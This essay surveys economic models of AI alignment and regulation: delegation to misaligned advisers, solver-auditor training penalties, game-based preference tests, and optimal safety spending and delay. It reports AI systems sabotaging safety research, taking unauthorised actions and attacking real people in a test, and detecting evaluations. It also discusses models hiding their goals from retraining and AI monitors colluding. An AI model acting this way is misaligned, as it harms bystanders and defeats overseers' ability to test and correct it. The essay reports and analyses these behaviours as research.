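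Suppose 30% of patients need the treatment, and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. With unlimited attributes, its advice would be worth nothing on average. The best limited attribute picks out about 16 of every 100 patients and guarantees that at least 16% of any group needs treatment. An aligned AI then raises the hospital's payoff by 16.3, and a misaligned one lowers it by 11.0, so the advice is worth 2.7 on average. At a 60% chance of misalignment, the best attribute picks out only about 8 of every 100 patients. The hospital should ignore the AI only when the chance of misalignment exceeds about 71%, and it should use unlimited attributes when the chance is below 35%.

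The hospital doesn't have to keep the AI ignorant. Both kinds of AI in the model already know the truth, and the hospital protects itself by not letting the advice depend on any other attribute. This protection also requires the hospital to make the final decision, so it wouldn't restrain a system that could book the operations itself.

Fudenberg and Liang list several limits of their model. The AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and they leave partial alignment to future work. The hospital decides only once, so it can't learn from earlier advice. The attributes are also as helpful or as harmful as possible, or, in one extension, a lottery between the two. These extremes make the results neat but probably exaggerate both the danger and the benefit. An AI that merely favoured one manufacturer's equipment would do much less harm than one trying to mistreat as many patients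 as it could.

Testing is another way to deal with an AI of unknown type. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and others in which the principal hides real tasks among many tests. The model assumes that the AI has imperfect memory and can't tell the tests from the real tasks. A misaligned AI then either behaves well to avoid detection or eventually reveals that it is misaligned. With enough tests, the principal does as well as if the AI were aligned.

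### Delegating one decision or all of them

The hospital delegates a single kind of decision. Delegating every decision requires much closer alignment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some technical assumptions, a person should be willing to let an AI make every possible decision only if it is almost perfectly aligned with her. This means that if she learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, she would rank every pair of options as it does.

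Suppose the AI ranks just one pair of options differently from the person delegating to it. One possible decision is a choice between only those two, and there the AI would pick the option that person considers worse. Someone who delegates every decision can't make an exception for that one.

If the AI makes a narrower range of decisions, a person can safely delegate to it even when their beliefs differ a good deal. Suppose a woman will be offered a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her AI shares her goals but is badly underconfident, so it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. If the bet costs 0.9, the AI refuses it even when rain is certain, missing a sure gain of 0.1, but she would have refused it too. If the bet costs 0.55, she would refuse it, while the AI accepts it only when it will rain and earns her 0.45 each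 time. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

A person can benefit from delegating to an agent even when their goals differ. Many people hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. If a client earns 4% a year alone, and the adviser earns 9% but takes 2 percentage points in fees, the client keeps 7% and is better off with the slightly misaligned adviser.

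Delegation can also change which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options open to an agent its reach. An AI might find opportunities that the person delegating to it couldn't, or have options she lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation. It might also get her into high-stakes automated negotiations. She should compare the decisions she would face alone with the ones the AI would face, and she may do better by delegating to a less aligned AI if it has better opportunities. But she may misjudge which situations the AI will get into, which may be the hardest thing to predict about a new system.

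### Penalties during training

Another approach is to change the agent's behaviour before delegating to it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence, which Gary Becker developed for crime in 1968, to training language models. One model, the solver, does a task, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the work. Training rewards and penalises both.

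The two models respond to each other, so a tougher penalty may not reduce bad work. Suppose the solver gains 2 from misbehaving and loses 10 if caught, while the auditor gains 10 for each catch and loses 1 for each check. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of the work, which makes the solver indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, and 10% of the work is bad, which makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. Doubling the penalty to 20 reduces the checking to 10% but leaves just as much bad work, because the auditor would have no reason to check if the solver behaved better. Doubling the reward for a catch would cut the bad work to 5%.

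Agarwal and colleagues also find that this equilibrium isn't stable, so they adjust the rewards during training. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked.

Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's responses to 28.6%. That was 52% below the best of the other training methods, all of which ended near 60%. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, 56.8% of the solver's responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple, fixed reward. However, the solver achieved this partly by declining more often, and it solved fewer of those tasks than the model with the simple reward. Each method had only one training run. Programming is also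 an unusually favourable case, because running the code shows whether it works.

### Whether AI systems have preferences

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for agents with private information. A sceptic might object that an AI system, unlike a person taking a job, has no stable preferences to discover. A language model's apparent preferences may change with the wording of a question or the setting in which a company deploys the model.

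LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that AI systems have no inherent values, only objectives that people program into them, and that misalignment arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. Even a system with exactly the right objective could go wrong if its users couldn't monitor or verify what it did, so part of the principal-agent problem remains whether or not the system has values of its own.

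Bergemann and colleagues reply more directly that, on one reading, "AI preferences" is just shorthand for coherent behaviour. Economists have long treated human preferences this way. If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them with a utility function without knowing what goes on in their head, and an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the brain makes a bid. Bergemann and colleagues expect AI systems to become more coherent, because stable choices make a system more valuable to its owner.

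The same approach applies to rewards. An AI system doesn't usually earn a wage, and it can't spend a training reward. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an "incentive" to do something only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Their results don't require the model to think about rewards.

This reply works only to the extent that the system's behaviour is coherent. No utility function could describe a system that chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as the three voters in Condorcet's example collectively do. Experiments, including ones in which models play economic games, can test how close real models come to this. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems may have such inconsistent preferences. They think their theorem is still informative, because if delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment even with a perfectly consistent AI, it can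 only be harder with an erratic and opaque one.

Incoherence matters more for some results than for others. A penalty that would deter a consistent agent may not reliably deter an erratic one. The hospital's protection in Fudenberg and Liang's model depends less on the AI being consistent. As long as the AI's figures match the hospital's data, the loss can't exceed the worst case, even if the AI is hostile or incoherent.

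## How economic and technical work on alignment differ

In most of the economic models so far, a developer can choose to make a system safer. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race do so by giving up speed, developers in Jensen and colleagues' model by spending compute, and companies in Tsoy's market by using training data that reduces the cost of errors at a known rate. Economists then ask how much safety developers will choose. Technical researchers ask whether any known method makes a system safe, how anyone could measure the result, and whether the method would still work on a stronger system.

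### When doubling the budget barely helps

Suppose a company could release a system worth 50 to society, and a disaster would cost 500. If the company spends 1 on safety, the risk of disaster is 20%. An optimist believes that each doubling of the budget halves the risk. A pessimist believes that it removes only a twentieth of the risk. The net value to society is 50, minus the safety budget, minus the average loss from disaster:

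| Safety budget | Risk (optimist) | Net value (optimist) | Risk (pessimist) | Net value (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −51 | 20% | −51 |
| 2 | 10% | −2 | 19% | −47 |
| 4 | 5% | 21 | 18% | −44.3 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 29.5 | 17.1% | −43.7 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 27.8 | 16.3% | −47.5 |

A budget of 8 is the best in the table on either view. The optimist would spend 8 and release the system. If competition led the company to spend only 2, the optimist would expect a government to do a lot of good by requiring 8. The pessimist would expect that requirement to achieve almost nothing, and would think society better off without the system at any of these budgets.

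The pessimist would hold the system back and pay for research. If that research cost 10 and had an even chance of finding a method as good as the optimist's, it would be worth 4.75 on average (half of 29.5, minus 10). This assumes the company would release nothing if the research failed.

Economic models can represent the pessimist's view. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, a low α means extra safety spending does little. But nobody has measured α well for advanced AI, and the relationship between spending and safety may not be a smooth curve. In the pilot study of Qwen models, training quickly removed a planted backdoor when the researchers knew its trigger but usually failed when they didn't. In the second case, the researchers lacked information that more compute may not provide.

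### What tests of recent models found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers still can't guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. AISI also reports there that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening.

Newer models are not reliably safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI also tested whether Anthropic's models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because its tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly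 detect when they are being tested.

That second problem makes it hard to tell whether the optimist or the pessimist is right. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but recognises half the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 5%. A developer that doubled its safety budget just before this model came out might conclude that the money had halved the risk. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

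Even an accurate failure rate can mislead. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* argues that a model's average behaviour can improve while its remaining failures become much more severe, because the model is more powerful and people rely on it more. If failures become half as common but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as large. An economist who modelled safety as a single number would have to decide whether it should reflect how often failures happen or how much damage they do.

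### What alignment researchers want from economists

In *Economics and AI Risk*, Charlotte Siegmann (2023) divides what economics could contribute into governance and controllability. Governance includes competition, compute prices and information sharing. Siegmann hopes that economic models could improve AI policy the way estimates of the social cost of carbon improved climate policy, but warns that AI may develop faster and be harder to quantify than climate change. Controllability means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, and Siegmann thinks economists' knowledge of incentives could also help with this.

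AISI's Alignment Project has turned the second idea into a list of open problems. In its four-part agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the project asks economists to treat AI systems as strategic agents, so that safety methods still work as the systems become more capable.

The first concerns what an AI system will choose to reveal. In debate, a proposed safety method, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Economists have many models of advisers who distort the truth, but these models usually assume the adviser's preferences stay fixed. A developer, however, can retrain an AI system in response to what it says. A system that knew this might hide its goals to keep them from being changed, and AISI wants to know how that would affect a debate.

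The second part deals with actions that nobody anticipated. AISI starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that a principal who doesn't know everything an agent can do should pay it a fixed share of the output. Suppose the principal knows of one method that produces 100 and costs the agent 16. If the agent gets 40% of the output, it earns 40 − 16 = 24 from this method. It will use an unknown method only if it earns at least as much that way, which requires an output of at least 60. The principal keeps 60% of the output, so she gets at least 36 whatever else the agent can do.

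AISI points out that the result assumes no action could severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent finds a free method that has an even chance of producing 200 or causing a loss of 1,000, and the agent can't pay for damage. It earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average, so it prefers this method to the known one. The principal gets 120 or loses 1,000, which is an average loss of 440. People worry that AI agents will take such actions, so the agenda includes finding the best contract when safety and usefulness conflict. Its suggested reading includes the work on incomplete contracts discussed earlier.

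The third part is about predicting the behaviour of agents that are cleverer than people but still limited. An economist could assume perfect play, and an engineer could extrapolate from current models, but AISI wants alternatives to both. The fourth part is about collusion. Some safety plans use one AI system to monitor another, but AI systems may be able to make more credible promises to each other than people can, for example by sharing their code. AISI asks what it would mean for two systems to be independent enough for such a plan to work.

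### Estimating a model's preferences from games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) study a language model much as experimental economists study people. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play three games with six sets of payoffs each, and repeated this 50 times. They compared its choices with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

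One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other can share the proceeds or keep them all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other rejects it.

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people. It opened the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and it shared the proceeds in the trust game 95% of the time, compared with 33%. Its cooperation also changed little with the payoffs. People's opening cooperation rose from 18% to 43% between the least and most favourable versions of the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o's rose from 94% to 98%.

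Lu and colleagues then estimated a utility function with three weights. The guilt weight measures how much a player dislikes getting more than the other player, and the envy weight measures how much it dislikes getting less. The Kantian weight, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, measures how much a player cares about what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

Suppose the first player has cooperated, and the second can either take 90 and leave 10 or cooperate so that both get 45. With GPT-4o's guilt weight of 0.61, and ignoring the other two weights, taking the 90 is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41, less than the 45 from cooperating. With people's average weight of 0.24, it is worth 71. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time here, and people 15%.

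Instructions alone didn't give GPT-4o the intended preferences. When the researchers told it to be purely self-interested, it still answered cooperation with cooperation almost every time in the prisoner's dilemmas. So they retrained it. One version learned from 400 worked examples of a self-interested player, and another from 400 examples of a player that gives equal weight to self-interest and the Kantian question. All the examples were prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers then estimated the weights again:

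| | Guilt | Envy | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| *Its target* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kantian version | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| *Its target* | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Kantian version came fairly close to its target, except on guilt. The self-interested version lost most of its guilt, but its Kantian weight moved the wrong way. It also didn't always act in its own interest. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated first every time, even though its stated beliefs about the other player implied that this would earn 27.5 on average, compared with about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have included too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice.

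Switching models can change an agent's apparent preferences, as retraining can. Without special training, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game. A developer that switched to one of them could therefore replace an overly generous agent with a selfish one.

### Beyond the games

Retraining also changed how the models behaved in situations that weren't in their training. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report that the Kantian version's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on one part of a social bias test rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Its tendency to invent facts didn't change.

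These are large gains from 400 examples about a simple game. If they hold up, some safety improvements may be much cheaper than the pessimist fears. But some of the gain might come from the retraining itself rather than the Kantian reasoning. Comparing the results with those of a model retrained on neutral examples could test this. Small amounts of training can also do harm. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training a model to write insecure code made its behaviour worse in unrelated areas.

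Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 if its passenger was a coworker and 20 if it was a family member. The Kantian version gave about 66 in both cases. Chen and colleagues say that the Kantian version came closest to human moral judgements. But on the most direct question, all three versions called sacrificing the passenger the moral choice every time, while 74% to 79% of people did.

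In the last test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the average price was 1.84 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for the self-interested version and 1.64 for the Kantian one. When they encouraged competition, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, in the same order. Each pairing had only three runs under each set of instructions.

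The Kantian utility function should lead to higher prices, although Lu and colleagues see the Kantian version's low prices as consistent with its moral preferences. A seller who considers what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price should favour the monopoly price. With the study's demand curve, two sellers with a Kantian weight of 0.5 would settle at about 1.71 in a single round, compared with 1.47 for two self-interested sellers. The function doesn't include customers, so a seller that followed it would be considerate towards its rival at its customers' expense. The retrained model may have learned a general idea of fairness from its examples instead of the utility function.

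### Games as a safety certificate

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use such games to certify AI systems before companies deploy them. An accredited evaluator would estimate a system's preferences and then put it through simulations of the market or institution it will work in. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its code. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of instructions, tools and type of work, and would lapse when any of these changed. Chen and colleagues compare this to the stress tests that banks must pass.

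They suggest two ways to get companies to take part. In the milder one, a developer that passed the tests and disclosed how it trained the model would get a safe harbour. If the model later caused harm, a court would presume that the developer hadn't been negligent unless someone proved otherwise. In the stronger one, the law would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

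A company could cheat by teaching its model to recognise the standard games and cooperate in them. To catch this, Chen and colleagues would vary the payoffs and wording and look for models that cooperate whatever the payoffs are. They would treat deliberate cheating as regulators treat carmakers that install software to fool emissions tests. That might deter a dishonest company, but a model can also learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

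The measurements would also need to be more consistent. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67 and its envy at 0.18, close to the human level. The February 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' paper reports 0.61 and 0.04, which makes GPT-4o much less envious than people. The wording of the instructions can matter even more. After the other player had defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with the original instructions for human participants, but 2% of the time with instructions adapted for a machine. An insurer that priced a policy on results from one set of instructions could badly misjudge how the model behaves under the other.

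Games are also better at measuring common behaviour than rare failures. The 50 sessions contained 900 plays. If a model passed 900 independent tests without failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300 (at 95% confidence). A system that made a million similar decisions could then fail more than 3,000 times. Certification through games therefore seems most useful for everyday conduct such as pricing and bargaining, where average behaviour matters most.

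### What a model says and what it does

Economists generally trust people's choices more than their statements. If someone claims to care about the environment but always buys the cheapest product, their stated preference differs from their revealed preference. AISI (2026) similarly defines alignment by behaviour, as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given.

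In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test, though no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

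An observer can infer a preference from a choice only by knowing what the chooser believed. The simplest economic reading of Mythos 5's attacks is that it cared more about completing its task than about the harm, but it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Suppose a model gains 1 unit of utility from completing the task and loses 4 from harming a real person. It would attack whenever it thought the chance that the target was real was below 25%. A model that cared nothing about harm would also attack, so an observer couldn't distinguish the two models from a single attack.

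To test whether a model attacks because it is indifferent to harm or because it believes its target is simulated, an evaluator could tell it that the target is a real person with no part in the test. If it attacked just as often, indifference would be the likelier explanation, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. The model might also conclude that the target is simulated because this lets it finish the task, much as a person makes excuses. In that case, asking about its beliefs separately, as Lu and colleagues did in their games, wouldn't reveal the belief it acts on.

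Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model whose reasoning can lead it to treat a real person as simulated is dangerous whatever its preferences are. The model's stated answers are still useful because they suggest that it could often identify the harm, so teaching it more about what people consider harmful probably wouldn't be enough.

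### The rational agent as a template

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2022) traces some of the difficulty to a model of behaviour that the two fields share. Economists often describe a person as *homo economicus*, a perfectly rational agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. AI researchers have tried to build a machine that does the same.

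Naudé objects that economists have tended to assume away the hard parts of making decisions. They study which choice is best for an agent with given goals, and pay less attention to how the agent gets its goals or works out the answer. An economist can leave those matters to the person being studied, but an engineer has to build them into the system. The engineer must choose the system's goal, decide whether the system may change it, stop the system from tampering with its own measure of success, and anticipate the intermediate goals it will adopt along the way.

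The standard agent also ignores other people, like the operator who earns 10 from a system that costs bystanders 15. Naudé calls the problem of including such costs formidable. Lu and colleagues' Kantian agent doesn't solve it, because it considers only what its own payoff would be if the other player copied it.

Naudé found the same limits reassuring. Expected utility theory works best in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the agent can list every possible outcome in advance. Naudé argued that AI systems confined to small worlds pose little threat of misalignment, and regarded an AI catastrophe as science fiction, but thought economists should still study it. This argument was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now, because a system that writes software and uses the internet for days at a time can meet situations that nobody listed.

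### Complaints about economists

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. His first example is the distinction between labour and capital. Economists normally picture labour as people and capital as the tools they use. A company could buy and copy an AGI like a machine, but the AGI could also found a company or invent a better machine. An economic model that treats AGI as one more tool leaves out most of what alignment researchers worry about.

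A commenter on the essay replied that economists are no more mistaken than other academics, most of whom doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade. The commenter added that economists' distrust of grand claims is generally healthy and makes them right more often. Byrnes answered that it is fine for economists to say AGI would have extreme effects but isn't coming soon, as long as they admit that they are taking sides in a dispute among AI experts. Byrnes was mainly criticizing economists who have never considered that AGI might be possible.

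That criticism doesn't apply to the economists who built the models of races and hostile advisers, since they take catastrophe seriously. It would be fairer to criticize many of those models for assuming that safety work succeeds if someone pays for enough of it. Some economists don't assume this. Jakub Growiec supports a pause in the race to AGI because researchers need more time to work on aligning its values. He thinks the obstacles to a pause are social and political, not technological.

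## How much safety and delay society should buy

Supporters of a pause think society is moving too fast. Economists measure how much too fast by comparing what developers do with what a social planner would do. The planner would spend on safety until another dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of protection, and would wait until another month of delay would do more harm than good. A developer counts only its own losses, so it spends less on safety and delays less.

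### The price of a 1% risk of death

The planner needs a price for risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. They get this figure by scaling up what people pay to avoid small risks, not by asking what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, for example, values their life at $10 million.

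In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to AI risk. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

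The $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 a person. Even small reductions can justify large budgets. Lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 a person, or $34 billion for a country of 340 million people. But nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk, so it is hard to know whether $34 billion would achieve even that reduction.

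### From a price to a budget

Jones has to assume an answer. In his main case, AI brings a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was left after that. If society spends a share *s* of its GDP on safety every year for ten years, the risk is

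0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10*s*).

His model puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending per year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
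| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These budgets seem far too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the effect on risk but only one year in the cost.

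If the cost covers all ten years, the same formula gives optimal spending of zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4%. A risk of 5% then justifies spending 8.3%, and the 15.8% figure is correct for a risk of 10% instead of 1%. At a risk of 1%, counting one future generation would justify spending about 5%.

Jones's broader conclusion, that society very likely spends too little, may still be right. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend in the corrected model is zero because the model assumes that even the first dollars achieve little. The first $34 billion would lower the risk by only about 4 in a million, less than the 10 in a million needed to justify the cost. Early spending in a neglected field could easily achieve more. Many experts also put the risk well above 1%.

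### How much risk faster growth is worth

That model assumes someone will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether society should use it at all if it could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's utility, but when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

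Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0 and that of a year of life today at 6, because a year of an average American's life is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year. If *c* is consumption relative to today's and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7. A planner would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. The limit falls to 7.1% if ordinary growth continues at 2% a year, since that would eventually provide much of the same gain without AI.

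When γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and the planner becomes reckless. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing and notes that many economists use higher values. He gets a similar contrast when the danger builds up over time. If each year of 10% growth carries a 1% risk of extinction and γ is 1, the planner lets AI run for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner never starts AI with either value of γ.

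Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In his model the planner discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and a constant stream of utility becomes worth a third more. Even with no gain in consumption, the planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

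Recent forecasts predict much smaller gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts the gain from rapid progress at about 10 years of life expectancy. By the same reasoning, going from 100 years to 110 would justify a risk of about 4.5%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that academic economists expect US growth of 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid. Using that rate instead of 10% in Jones's formula, with γ at 2, lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 2.1%.

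People would also disagree about the gamble because they consume different amounts. When γ is 2, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, while one who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. By this measure, the poorer person has more to gain from growth and less to lose, and would accept more risk. A single planner has to average over these differences, and the $10 million value of a life applies only to Americans.

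### Waiting to learn, or learning by using

Jones's planner knows the risk, but a real government may learn about it later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue that society should adopt AI gradually in that case. They also find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Faster progress makes the technology more valuable if it is safe, but also increases the harm it could do.

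Waiting can be better for society even when a technology is probably safe. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 10 this year and 50 in later years. Otherwise it does permanent harm of 100. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 on average. If society could find out for certain by waiting a year, it would adopt the technology only if it were safe, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average. A company that received all the benefit but bore only a quarter of the harm would adopt now, because that would be worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 25 = 43 to it, compared with 40 from waiting.

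Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest that combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors could work best.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that society may learn nothing by waiting, because some harms become visible only when people use AI in the real world. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the possible replacement of workers as examples. In the example above, a year's delay in which society learned nothing would reduce the technology's value from 28 to 20. Gans concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption.

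In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Suppose society tries the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year, which brings a tenth of the first year's benefit or a tenth of the harm, and reveals whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The trial is worth 0.8 × 51 − 0.2 × 10 = 38.8, nearly as much as learning by waiting. But this works only if a small trial does small harm. If the trial could cause the full harm of 100, it would be worth 20.8, less than adopting the technology outright. Gans's argument is therefore strong when the harm is cheating in schools, but weak when an AI system might escape human control, because a single escaped copy could be enough to cause the full harm.

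Both kinds of learning can happen at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator who doesn't know exactly what a company has learned or what it wants. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has private evidence of danger, and society benefits from its caution. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

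### What a year's delay might buy

Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival doesn't get ahead. Like the three-lab model discussed earlier, Gan's scenario assumes 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

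Without new safety research, the final AI system in this scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to reach the ceiling. Even with all of a lab's compute devoted to safety, each halving takes about three months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

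Gan's solution is for the lab to do only safety research at first, and then develop AI at the original pace. Because compute doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to do research that would have taken half of it a year earlier, and it can put the rest into more safety research. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the lab to keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of safety work is enough, and the loss is 4.1%.

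Gan doesn't measure the risk and the lost services in the same units, but few planners would hesitate to make that trade. The difficulty is that the regulator has to make its promise before it knows how productive safety research is.

### Where the probabilities come from

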